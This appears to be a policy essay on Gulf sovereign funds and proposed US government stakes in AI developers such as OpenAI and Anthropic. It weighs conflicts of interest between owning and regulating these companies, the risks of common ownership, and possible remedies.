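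| February 2026 | MGX and QIA | Anthropic | Part of a $30 billion round, which MGX co-led |
| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI | Part of a $122 billion round, which MGX co-led |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | Part of a $65 billion round |
| November 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | More shares when the company listed |

The four rounds that MGX joined between January and May 2026 raised $237 billion in total. That was more than half of the $416.6 billion that all AI companies raised in the first half of the year, according to Ya Libnan.

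None of these funds is known to have a seat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. The FTX shares carried no votes. MGX's votes at Anthropic can't decide anything while the founders agree. An MGX spokesperson put the unrealized gain on the Anthropic stake at about $20 billion on the first day of trading, when the company was worth roughly $1.6 trillion. The stake must therefore have been worth more than that gain, or at least 1.2% of the company.

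American law is one reason for the lack of board seats. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can block foreign investments that threaten national security. It can review any investment that gives a foreigner control. In companies with sensitive technology, it can also review a small investment that comes with a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. A state fund that asks for neither is much less likely to be reviewed.

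The Gulf funds have accepted stakes without control in other deals. Fortune reports that L'IMAD, PIF and QIA were planning to put about $24 billion into Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. Paramount had told American regulators that the three would take shares without votes or board seats. But MGX owns 15% of the company that runs TikTok's American business, and one of its executives is among that company's seven directors.

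MGX owns shares in three rival companies, which raises a separate concern about competition. Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), a report from the UAE's state news agency, describes a board meeting in October at which Tahnoon and his colleagues reviewed revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was yet listed. An investor with private figures from two competitors could help one against the other or discourage both from cutting prices, although there is no evidence that MGX has done so.

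### Data centers and chips

In May 2025, seven months after MGX first bought OpenAI shares, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and the campus could grow to five gigawatts. MGX had also become one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program in the United States.

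Saudi Arabia and Qatar also combined investments with construction. Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI within the next few months. QIA set up an AI company, Qai, which formed a $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build data centers.

MGX also buys computing capacity abroad. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. In France, MGX is planning a data center campus of up to three gigawatts with a state bank and the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access.

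The Gulf states might have attracted the same data centers without owning any shares in the companies, because OpenAI needed electricity and construction money quickly and they had both. But an AI developer that depends on one government for funding, land and electricity has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, whether or not that government can vote its shares.

Data centers also need chips, and the Gulf states needed the US government's permission to buy them. The Biden administration had limited exports of the most advanced American chips to the region, partly because it feared China would get access to them. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a plan that would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up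 to 35,000 of these chips.

### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's crypto company

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's envoy to the Middle East. At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, had signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. Trump family entities received $187 million of the $250 million due at the start.

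Two G42 executives, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's five-member board, according to the Journal. Both also attended MGX's board meeting in October 2026, Al Bayan reports.

MGX itself did business with World Liberty. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty receives dollars for the tokens and keeps the interest those dollars earn. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn it $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump agreed to the chip plan in Abu Dhabi.

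World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the sale of the 49% stake, and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. The White House said the president's children manage his assets in a trust and he has no conflict of interest. Trump said he hadn't known about the investment. The New York Times, which investigated the stablecoin deal in 2025, found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

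The Saudi case gives the denials some support. In November 2025, Humain received permission for the same number of chips as G42, even though Saudi Arabia has no known stake in World Liberty. The administration also had a policy reason for both approvals, since it wanted the Gulf to build on American technology instead of Chinese. But the comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia had its own financial ties to the president's family, including the $2 billion in Kushner's firm. The timing of the payments is consistent with a purchase of influence but doesn't prove one.

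It is troubling for a public fund that this question arose at all. Tahnoon's companies were seeking chips from the American government while another of his companies was paying the president's family. Rules about who votes the shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would not have covered the chip requests or the payments.

### Dario Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was once more cautious about Gulf money. When FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in early 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, although Mubadala was allowed to buy. In July 2025 Wired published an internal message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

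Amodei wrote that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without it. He admitted that taking the money would enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei also explained that an investor without votes could still gain influence, because a company that hopes for more money in the next round will hesitate to offend the people who might provide it. He called this soft power and worried that the largest investments might come with requests, such as building data centers in the region. His answer was to accept purely financial investments, see how much money was available on those terms, and refuse anything else.

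QIA invested two months later. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, joined the next round, and bought more shares when the company listed. The listing came while a UAE delegation was trying to deepen ties with American companies, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Anthropic does not appear to have given up any formal control in return. Amodei also kept criticizing chip sales to China, including in January 2026, shortly before MGX's largest known role in an Anthropic funding round. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the sales he criticized were not to the UAE. Publicly opposing a large chip sale to Abu Dhabi would be stronger evidence.

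Anthropic's need for Gulf money has probably fallen since the memo. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company offered in November, so it could have turned MGX away and still sold every share. The soft power Amodei described was strongest when few other investors could invest as much.

An American fund that started with donated shares would gain this kind of power only if Congress later let it invest cash, particularly during a slump when other investors had left.

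### The Santiago Principles and the scoreboards

Western governments worried about the motives of state funds well before the AI boom, especially when several of them bought stakes in American and European banks in 2007 and 2008. In response, 26 funds and the International Monetary Fund agreed in 2008 on the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines on a fund's legal basis, governance and investments. Under these guidelines, managers should carry out the fund's strategy independently, and the fund should disclose any investment decisions it makes for noneconomic reasons.

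Nobody enforces them. Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025) notes that members assess themselves every three years and that no outsider audits or scores the results. Norway's fund left the members' forum in 2016 and is still among the most transparent in the world, so membership is a poor guide to how a fund behaves.

Outsiders have also tried to rate these funds. The Truman Scoreboard, named after the American economist who created it, was last updated in 2019. The Linaburg-Maduell Transparency Index still has a web page, but the date of its scores is unclear. The most current is the annual scoreboard of Global SWF, a research firm that follows state investors. The firm uses public information to answer 25 yes-or-no questions about each of 200 funds. Ten questions are on governance, ten on sustainability and five on resilience, and each yes adds four percentage points to a fund's score.

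In Global SWF's 2025 ratings, PIF was one of nine funds to score 100%, and Mubadala scored 92%. PIF, which is chaired by a crown prince with almost unlimited power, ranked above Norway's fund, the usual model of good governance. The order reversed the next year, after the firm changed three of its questions. Global SWF (2026) lists Norway's fund among nine perfect scorers, but not PIF.

The averages for each country in 2025 look quite different from PIF's score. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates political rights and civil liberties.

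| Country | Funds assessed | Average score | Freedom House rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3 | 91% | 98% |
| United States | 32 | 62% | 83% |
| Qatar | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| UAE | 10 | 49% | 18% |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 49% | 8% |

With PIF at 100%, the other three Saudi funds must have averaged about 32%. PIF has clearly worked to raise its score. Its American subsidiary, USSA International (2026), promoted the latest ranking in a social media post, which it had to file with the Justice Department as an agent of a foreign government. According to the post, PIF rose from 71st place in 2021 to the top two among sovereign wealth funds worldwide.

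The scoreboard mostly measures disclosure. Its question on governance structure is whether the fund "provide[s] clarity" about it, and 92% of funds pass. PIF can pass by publishing that the crown prince is its chair. No question covers whether he can overrule the staff, whether anyone can dismiss him, or how the fund votes its shares. Even if Global SWF added a question about political independence and PIF failed it, PIF would lose only about four points. Other questions reward a net zero target or an annual sustainability report, which are unrelated to who controls the fund.

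Global SWF is open about some of these limits. It notes that ADIA's chief executive belongs to the royal family, which "may not be perceived as a best practice elsewhere". It also discloses that 45 of the 200 funds are or have been its customers, though none pays to be assessed. Funds have five weeks to respond to their provisional scores, and nine of the 14 largest sovereign wealth funds secured a higher score this way in 2025. Some of these increases are healthy, because a fund can raise its score by publishing its accounts. But Congress could design an American AI fund that scored 100% and still let the president direct every shareholder vote.

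### The commercial record

The Gulf funds can reasonably say that they invest to make money. MGX has made a large gain on Anthropic, and its managers now answer to outside investors as well as to Tahnoon. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the firm's new fund as the first for which Abu Dhabi relied on outsiders in this way. The fund closed at $49 billion, and its outside investors include pension funds, which would be unlikely to tolerate a manager that gave up returns to please a minister.

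Mubadala has 44% of its portfolio in the United States and more than 80 direct investments there (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). That exposure gives it good reason not to alarm American regulators. Its owners can also wait decades for a return, which suits AI companies that lose money for years. The ruler faces no election, so he has less need than an American president to sell shares for a pre-election payout.

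Across the region, though, returns have been ordinary. Global SWF calculates, partly from estimates, that 32 state investors in the Middle East and North Africa averaged 5.2% a year from 2015 to 2024. European state investors averaged 5.4%, and a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds earned 7.5%.

*Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026), a study for a German research institute, finds that the Saudi, Emirati and Qatari funds are mostly not direct instruments of foreign policy. They widen their governments' options by investing in fields such as arms, media and new technology and by working with influential people. Roll also notes that the funds' decisions are so opaque that it is often hard to separate commercial motives from political ones.

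Microsoft has also gained influence over G42, Tahnoon's AI company. In 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Tahnoon's fund, by contrast, has no board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. As part of its turn towards American partners, G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

No Gulf fund is known to have directed an AI company's decisions, such as when to release a model or what it may say. The funds have had little formal power to do so, since their stakes are small and others control the boards. They do use their power where they own more. PIF, for example, owns most of the electric carmaker Lucid, and Roll counts Lucid among the companies whose strategy the fund can influence. Pressure of the kind Amodei described would also be hard to detect, because a company can avoid a subject to keep an investor happy without any recorded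 vote.

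## When the government is both owner and regulator

The Gulf funds don't regulate the American companies they invest in, but an American fund would belong to the government that does. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute whom Leddy quotes, argues that a regulator with a stake in AI companies can't stay neutral, because it also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". The argument has four steps:

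1. A public fund gains when AI companies become more valuable.
2. Strict rules can make them less valuable.
3. The officials who answer for the fund also shape the rules.
4. The rules will therefore be weaker than they would have been without the fund.

The first step is nearly true by definition. Under Sanders's bill, if a $7 trillion fund lost 10% of its value, Congress could spend $35 billion less each year, and payments to citizens would fall too.

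Regulation often lowers a company's value, but some rules make established companies more valuable. A testing requirement that costs $500 million a year would be a minor expense for Google but might keep a start-up out of the market. Sanders's levy would spare small companies, so the government would own half of each established company and none of their smallest challengers. The American Action Forum warns that companies could use the government's board seats to lobby for barriers against new competitors. A government that owned shares might therefore want strict rules, as long as they hurt competitors more than the companies it owned. It would also have a reason to prevent a disaster that could ruin those companies.

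The third step depends on who holds the shares. Sanders's bill puts the fund's commission inside the Treasury, while the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the separation of AI businesses. But since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can probably dismiss the heads of both. If the Commerce Department held the shares instead, as it does at Intel, it would be both investor and examiner, because it also tests new AI models.

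### What a fall in value would cost the Treasury

Defenders of public ownership can reasonably reply that governments already lose tax revenue when rules reduce companies' profits, yet still regulate banks and drug makers.

Suppose a new safety rule cuts the value of a $1 trillion AI company by 10%, or $100 billion, because investors expect lower profits. Shareholders own what is left after the 21% federal corporate tax, so their $100 billion loss means a loss of about $127 billion before tax ($100 billion divided by 0.79). The Treasury loses the other $27 billion in tax revenue over the years.

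| What the government has | Loss on its shares | Loss of future corporate tax | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax alone | None | $27 billion | $27 billion |
| Corporate tax and a 5% stake | $5 billion | $27 billion | $32 billion |
| Corporate tax and a 50% stake | $50 billion | $27 billion | $77 billion |

The government already has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits. At the full corporate tax rate, a 5% stake would increase that interest by less than a fifth, while a 50% stake would nearly triple it. Many companies pay less than the full rate, but even at 10%, a $110 billion fall in profits would reduce tax revenue by about $11 billion, twice the government's loss on a 5% stake. On financial grounds alone, the conflict of interest between owning and regulating these companies is therefore not a good objection to a small stake, but it remains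 an objection to the 50% stake under Sanders's levy.

Taxes also give the government an interest in the whole economy rather than in a few companies. If a rule drives customers from OpenAI to another profitable American business, the Treasury collects much of the tax from that business instead, but a fund that owns OpenAI shares loses value. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. A rule that slowed AI's replacement of workers could protect that revenue while lowering the fund's value.

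Politicians also notice share prices more than they notice tax forecasts. After Nvidia invested in Intel, Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself looking at a chart of Intel's stock, according to Calcalist's *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump*. So even a 5% stake could affect a president's decisions more than its dollar value suggests.

### Washington's power over AI companies in December 2026

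The federal government has few binding rules specifically for the most advanced AI models, and the White House has mostly preferred agreements with the companies. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for evaluations led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

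On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that developers take part voluntarily, but it is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. When news broke a month later that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios.

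On September 29, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, the two sides set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

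Regulating through voluntary accords makes the conflict of interest harder to see. Congress has to vote to weaken a law, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before weakening a regulation. But under a voluntary accord, an official can go easy on a company just by accepting a weak audit or not asking for another week of testing. In September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the June order, because the government was reviewing models through a confidential process (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). If the government also owned shares, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had approved a model because the model was safe or because the shares would rise.

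### How the government has treated the companies it partly owns

While the Intel deal was under discussion, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government did not intend to meddle in the company's business and that nonvoting shares would prevent it from doing so, according to Fortune (2025). The shares ended up carrying votes, though the Commerce Department promised to cast nearly all of them as Intel's board recommends. But officials have found other ways to help Intel.

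The government bought its Intel shares at $20.47 each, and by the end of May 2026 it had a paper gain of $43 billion. The Taipei Times (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, partly credits Lutnick, who personally pushed Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple to do business with Intel. Apple's case is the most troubling. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) recounts that when Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies, and Intel's shares jumped.

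Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute, opposes all such stakes. The administration wanted more chips made in American factories before it owned part of Intel, so it might have pressed Cook even without the stake. Officials' help also had limits. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in September 2025 but did not promise to use its factories. Calcalist reported that Nvidia had tested Intel's newest production process and then stopped. Foreign chipmakers with American factories still worry that officials will steer customers to Intel. A Commerce official replied that Lutnick talks to every company and that the stake gives Intel a chance to succeed without favoring it.

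In smaller deals, the government mixes its roles more openly. It agreed to buy 10% of Trilogy Metals, a Canadian mining company, in a deal that also approved a road in Alaska the company needed to reach its claims. Trilogy's shares rose from $2.09 to as much as $10.60 within days, then fell back to $3.62 by late August 2026, according to *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026). MP Materials, which mines rare earths, got a guaranteed price well above the market price. The Pentagon put $1 billion into L3Harris's rocket-motor business, and three months later the administration and Lockheed Martin gave L3Harris two contracts that L3Harris called its largest to date.

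The Cato Institute counts 31 of these deals. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that the administration has stretched federal law to make them. In each case, officials could cite a reason unrelated to the share price, such as a shortage of missiles or China's dominance in rare earths. But together the cases suggest that a government with a stake in a company will promote it to customers and help it with permits and contracts, though in none of them did an agency relax a safety rule.

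The US government was both an owner and a regulator of General Motors from 2009, when the Treasury took about 60% of the carmaker, until December 2013, when it sold its last shares. Two months later GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 claims for deaths. The federal agency for car safety had considered opening an investigation in 2010, while the government owned most of GM, but decided against it. That year it fined Toyota, GM's rival, a record $16.4 million over sticking accelerator pedals.

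The agency had also declined to investigate GM's airbags in 2007, when the government owned none of the company, so the sequence is weaker evidence of favoritism than it looks. Later inquiries blamed GM for withholding information and the agency for misunderstanding how the airbags worked. They found no order from the Treasury. The case shows that favoritism is hard to prove even after years of investigation, and that a regulator can easily miss a defect without any financial motive.

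### The tobacco settlement

American states once became financially dependent on an industry they were trying to restrain. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. Although the states received no shares, their payments rise with inflation and fall when the companies sell fewer cigarettes.

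In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a bond of $12 billion. It said the bond might force it into bankruptcy and make it miss a payment of about $2.6 billion that it owed the states in April. More than 30 states that had sued the industry five years earlier then asked the judge to reduce the bond, and he cut it by almost half. Around 40 states have since limited the size of such bonds, in some cases only for tobacco companies.

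States also passed laws requiring cigarette makers outside the settlement to set aside money for possible future claims. This was partly fair, since those companies would otherwise have had lower costs. But the laws also protected the market share of the companies that were paying the states, much as an AI fund might protect established developers.

But the states kept regulating tobacco. Most raised cigarette taxes after 1998, and many banned smoking in restaurants and bars. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to less than 12% in the early 2020s. Cigarette taxes eased the states' conflict of interest, because a higher tax brought in money even as it reduced sales.

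The states accepted a gradual decline in smoking but defended the tobacco industry when a court threatened it with sudden bankruptcy. A government with AI shares might behave similarly. It could accept audits and a month of testing but resist a long halt to training or a court judgment large enough to bankrupt a company. The last two measures would matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous. The U.S. Senate bill forbids using the fund's own money to rescue a failing AI company, but it doesn't stop Congress from paying for a rescue out of the ordinary budget or regulators from being lenient with a company to keep it in business.

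### Officials who use a stake to steer or punish

The opposite danger is that officials put too much pressure on companies. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers from the shareholder lawsuit over Intel, which show how the government got its shares. In August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict.

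Intel gave the government about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already won. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in China. A shareholder who is suing over the deal calls it extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and secured the immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10.

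The government owned no Intel shares when it applied this pressure. It used grants and the threat of its displeasure, and it can use the same tools on other companies in which it has no stake. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. Trump publicly asked for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day without a shareholder vote. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board voted after hearing from senior officials. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that officials had spent the weekend planning and had offered the company assurances.

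Still, a stake would give officials access and influence they now lack. A director appointed by the fund would see plans for unannounced models and could raise a political complaint as if it were ordinary business. That could affect what AI models are allowed to say. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A court would probably recognize a threat to cancel a contract, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a government director had made a threat by asking for a "less divisive" chatbot at a board meeting and then voting on the chief executive's pay.

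A government can also use a special share to control a company openly. Lincicome notes that in 2025 the administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. Many of the workers there were presumably grateful, but the company's other owners have to pay to keep the plant open, and a president could make the same decision in a state he needed to win.

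Owning shares in a company makes it more expensive for the government to punish that company. If a president canceled a company's contracts and it lost $100 billion in value, a fund with half the shares would lose $50 billion. A president would have less reason to hesitate over punishing a company in which the fund owned nothing. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that declined to give shares might face a regulator that was part-owner of all its rivals, and that threat could pressure developers into giving.

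Foreign customers may also object. Intel earned 76% of its revenue abroad in its 2024 financial year, and warned investors that having the US government as its largest shareholder could hurt those sales (Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt*). A European hospital or ministry might be even warier of an AI service if American officials sat on the board of the company that makes it.

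### One owner for every laboratory

A fund with shares in all the leading AI developers would be a common owner, an investor with stakes in several competing companies. Suppose a price cut by OpenAI would raise its profit by $10 billion and cost Anthropic $12 billion. An investor who owned only OpenAI would want the price cut. A fund that owned half of each company would gain $5 billion and lose $6 billion, so it would prefer high prices at both.

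Economists estimate how strongly this affects a company by calculating how much its managers would care about a rival's profit if they weighed every owner's interests by that owner's control. For companies A and B, the weight on B's profit is

(sum over A's owners of control of A × stake in B) ÷ (sum over A's owners of control of A × stake in A).

In the earlier example, the fund has 50% of company A and A's founder has 30.5%. The calculation here assumes that control matches the size of each stake, that the many small holders have no influence, and that the founder owns nothing in company B, where the fund also has 50%. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the denominator is 0.25 plus 0.305 × 0.305, or about 0.343. The weight is therefore about 0.73, so A's managers would treat a dollar of B's profit as worth 73 cents of A's profit. If the fund had only 5% of each company and A's founder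 had 61% of A, the weight would be less than 0.01.

Researchers disagree about whether real managers behave this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu published the best-known evidence in 2018. They compared American airline routes from 2001 to 2014 and found that fares rose where the airlines' owners overlapped more. Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. Part of their evidence came from BlackRock's purchase of another large asset manager in 2009, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to airlines.

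Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the airline data in 2022 and found that overlapping ownership had no effect on fares. The first study's measure combines airline ownership with each airline's share of passengers on a route, and they traced the link with fares to the passenger shares. A busy summer can change both fares and market shares without any action by investors. The first study's result also depended on how it treated bankrupt airlines, whose shareholders lose control to a court and the creditors. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal, another industry with overlapping owners, and found that prices fitted ordinary competition better than competition weakened by shared ownership.

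It is also unclear how an investor with about 5% of an airline would get it to raise fares. Miguel Antón and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such investors don't have to ask. They found that when rival companies have more owners in common, executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance, so the executives have less reason to compete for customers.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about airlines. But their findings are less reassuring about Sanders's fund. Asset managers own small stakes and rarely choose directors, while his fund would own half of every company and send representatives with the same instructions to all the boards.

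Section 8 of the Clayton Act stops one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. It does not stop one investor from owning shares in both, as millions of people with index funds do. The American Action Forum therefore goes too far when it cites Section 8 to call common ownership generally illegal. The Justice Department has read "person" to include an organization that sends different delegates to rival boards, so the law might seem to apply to the fund's representatives. But the Supreme Court held in 2004 that people can't sue the Postal Service under antitrust law, because it is part of the government, and the same may be true of the commission.

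That would leave the bill's own ban on coordination, which has gaps besides the lack of a safety exception. The ban restricts how the commission uses the rights attached to its shares, but it might not cover how a representative later votes as a director. It sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce it while all the representatives must pursue the same goals. Common ownership can also weaken competition without coordination, if each representative separately decides that a price war would hurt the fund.

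Some people concerned about AI safety might welcome weaker competition. Each laboratory has a reason to release models quickly so that rivals don't get ahead, and a shared owner could remove that reason. Suppose that skipping outside tests would earn company A $20 billion and cost company B $30 billion in lost customers and added risk of an accident that discredits the whole industry. If A's managers valued each dollar of B's loss at 73 cents, they would count that loss as about $22 billion, more than A's gain, and wait for the tests. If they valued each dollar at less than one cent, they would release the model without waiting.

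The same mechanism produces both the safer release and the higher prices. Anyone who believes that common owners can slow a race should also expect them to charge customers more. If the critics of the airline study are right, there is less reason to expect either effect. A fund could try to get the safer release without the higher prices by putting safety ahead of returns, but the bill's ban on coordination could make that difficult. The fund also wouldn't own shares in Chinese developers or in American ones too small for the levy. If those developers kept working at full speed, the fund would be under pressure to let its own companies do the same.

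### Possible remedies

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, policy researcher Kalash (2026) thinks a small public stake could be acceptable under strict conditions. Kalash proposes keeping the fund outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI, capping or suspending its voting rights, and giving the companies no exemption from competition, liability or safety law.

A government can assign ownership and regulation to separate agencies, as Norway's parliament did in 1972 when it set up a state oil company and a separate oil regulator. In 2011, Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller examined ten oil-producing countries to see whether others could copy this. Separation worked best where the civil service was capable and parties really competed for power, while some countries with a dominant ruler did well without it. The United States has competing parties, but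 a president who controlled both agencies could overrule a safety regulator to benefit the fund. Separation would still keep a company's confidential safety reports away from the people who manage its shares, and would give regulators less reason to consider the share price.

Giving up votes and board seats would remove one way for the government to steer a company, and most of the concern about common ownership. The government would still have a financial interest in the companies, and officials can act on it without votes, as they did when they helped Intel through telephone calls and trade policy. A fund without votes would also no longer be useful as a check on the companies, and Sanders wants the fund largely for that purpose.

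Congress could require the fund to sell its AI shares on a fixed timetable and invest the proceeds in a world index. If the fund then held about 9% of its money in the largest AI and chip companies, as Norway's does, it would lose about 0.9% of its value when their shares fell 10%, rather than the 10% it would lose if it held only AI shares. A $60 billion holding would be easy to sell, but selling a $7 trillion one over ten years would mean finding buyers for $700 billion of shares a year, about six times what Anthropic raised in its record listing. Officials would also be most anxious about share prices during the sale. A fixed timetable would at least stop them from waiting for higher prices, and governments can accept a loss, as the Treasury did when it sold its GM shares for about $10 billion less than it had put in.

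Lincicome also wants Congress to set terms for selling the government's existing stakes, but doubts that any administration will want to sell, because private investors might then sell their shares as well.

Axios mentions two ways the companies could pay cash instead of giving up shares: a percentage of their pre-tax income, or a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Either would bring in money without giving the government a vote or a board seat. But the states that received tobacco settlement money were also paid in cash, and they defended the companies because the payments depended on cigarette sales. A token tax would create a similar incentive, since the government would earn more when people used AI more. A share of income would resemble the existing corporate tax, and would bring in nothing from a company with losses as large as those OpenAI expected in 2026.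 A fixed yearly charge would give the government a financial interest only in keeping the companies solvent, not in their growth, but the public would get no share of the gains if AI companies became as valuable as their investors hope.

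## Would such a fund constrain concentrated AI power or legitimize it?

Senator Sanders wants a public fund that can restrain AI companies, while some critics expect a fund to make the companies' power easier to accept. A fund constrains a company if it stops or changes a decision the company would otherwise have made. It legitimizes the company's power if it makes people more willing to accept the control that founders and directors already have. A fund could do both, for example if it blocked a few minor decisions and the public then stopped worrying about the major ones.

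Philosophers distinguish between an authority that people accept and one that deserves their acceptance. If a fund made AI companies answer to the public, people would have good reason to object less. But a fund might quiet their objections without making the companies accountable.

### The case for constraint

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on the writing, art and code of millions of people, so the public should share in the decisions as well as the money. His fund would give the public real control only if four things were true:

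- The fund has enough votes to win.
- The directors it chooses answer to the public.
- Those directors know enough to act.
- The decisions that matter come before the board.

Even if each of these four were 75% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be only about 32%.

Half of the votes would usually be enough to control a company, although special shares might protect the people who control Anthropic and OpenAI. But the fund might lose votes if it had to sell shares to pay citizens. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) considers this a contradiction in Sanders's plan. Congress could put control first and tell people to expect small payments, but the bill would then lose much of its appeal.

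Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once the government had taken half of the companies to slow them down. That is probably right, and the fall in value would be a useful measure of how much constraint investors expected. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has 100 shares, and Sanders's levy doubles the number to 200. If the share price fell from $10 billion to $5 billion, the company would still be worth $1 trillion, and investors would evidently expect the fund to change very little. If the price fell to $4 billion, the company would be worth $800 billion, so investors would expect the fund's involvement to cost $200 billion, though part of that might reflect a fear of bad management rather than constraint.

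The commissioners' link to the public is weak, because the president could probably dismiss them and voters choose a president for many other reasons. The best reply is that the AI companies' founders don't face voters at all. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see the debate as one about democracy and ask whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public discussion. They also criticize the Trump administration for buying stakes in companies with little or no public debate. Their argument supports a fund whose commissioners explain their votes in public, but offers little support for stakes that officials negotiate in private.

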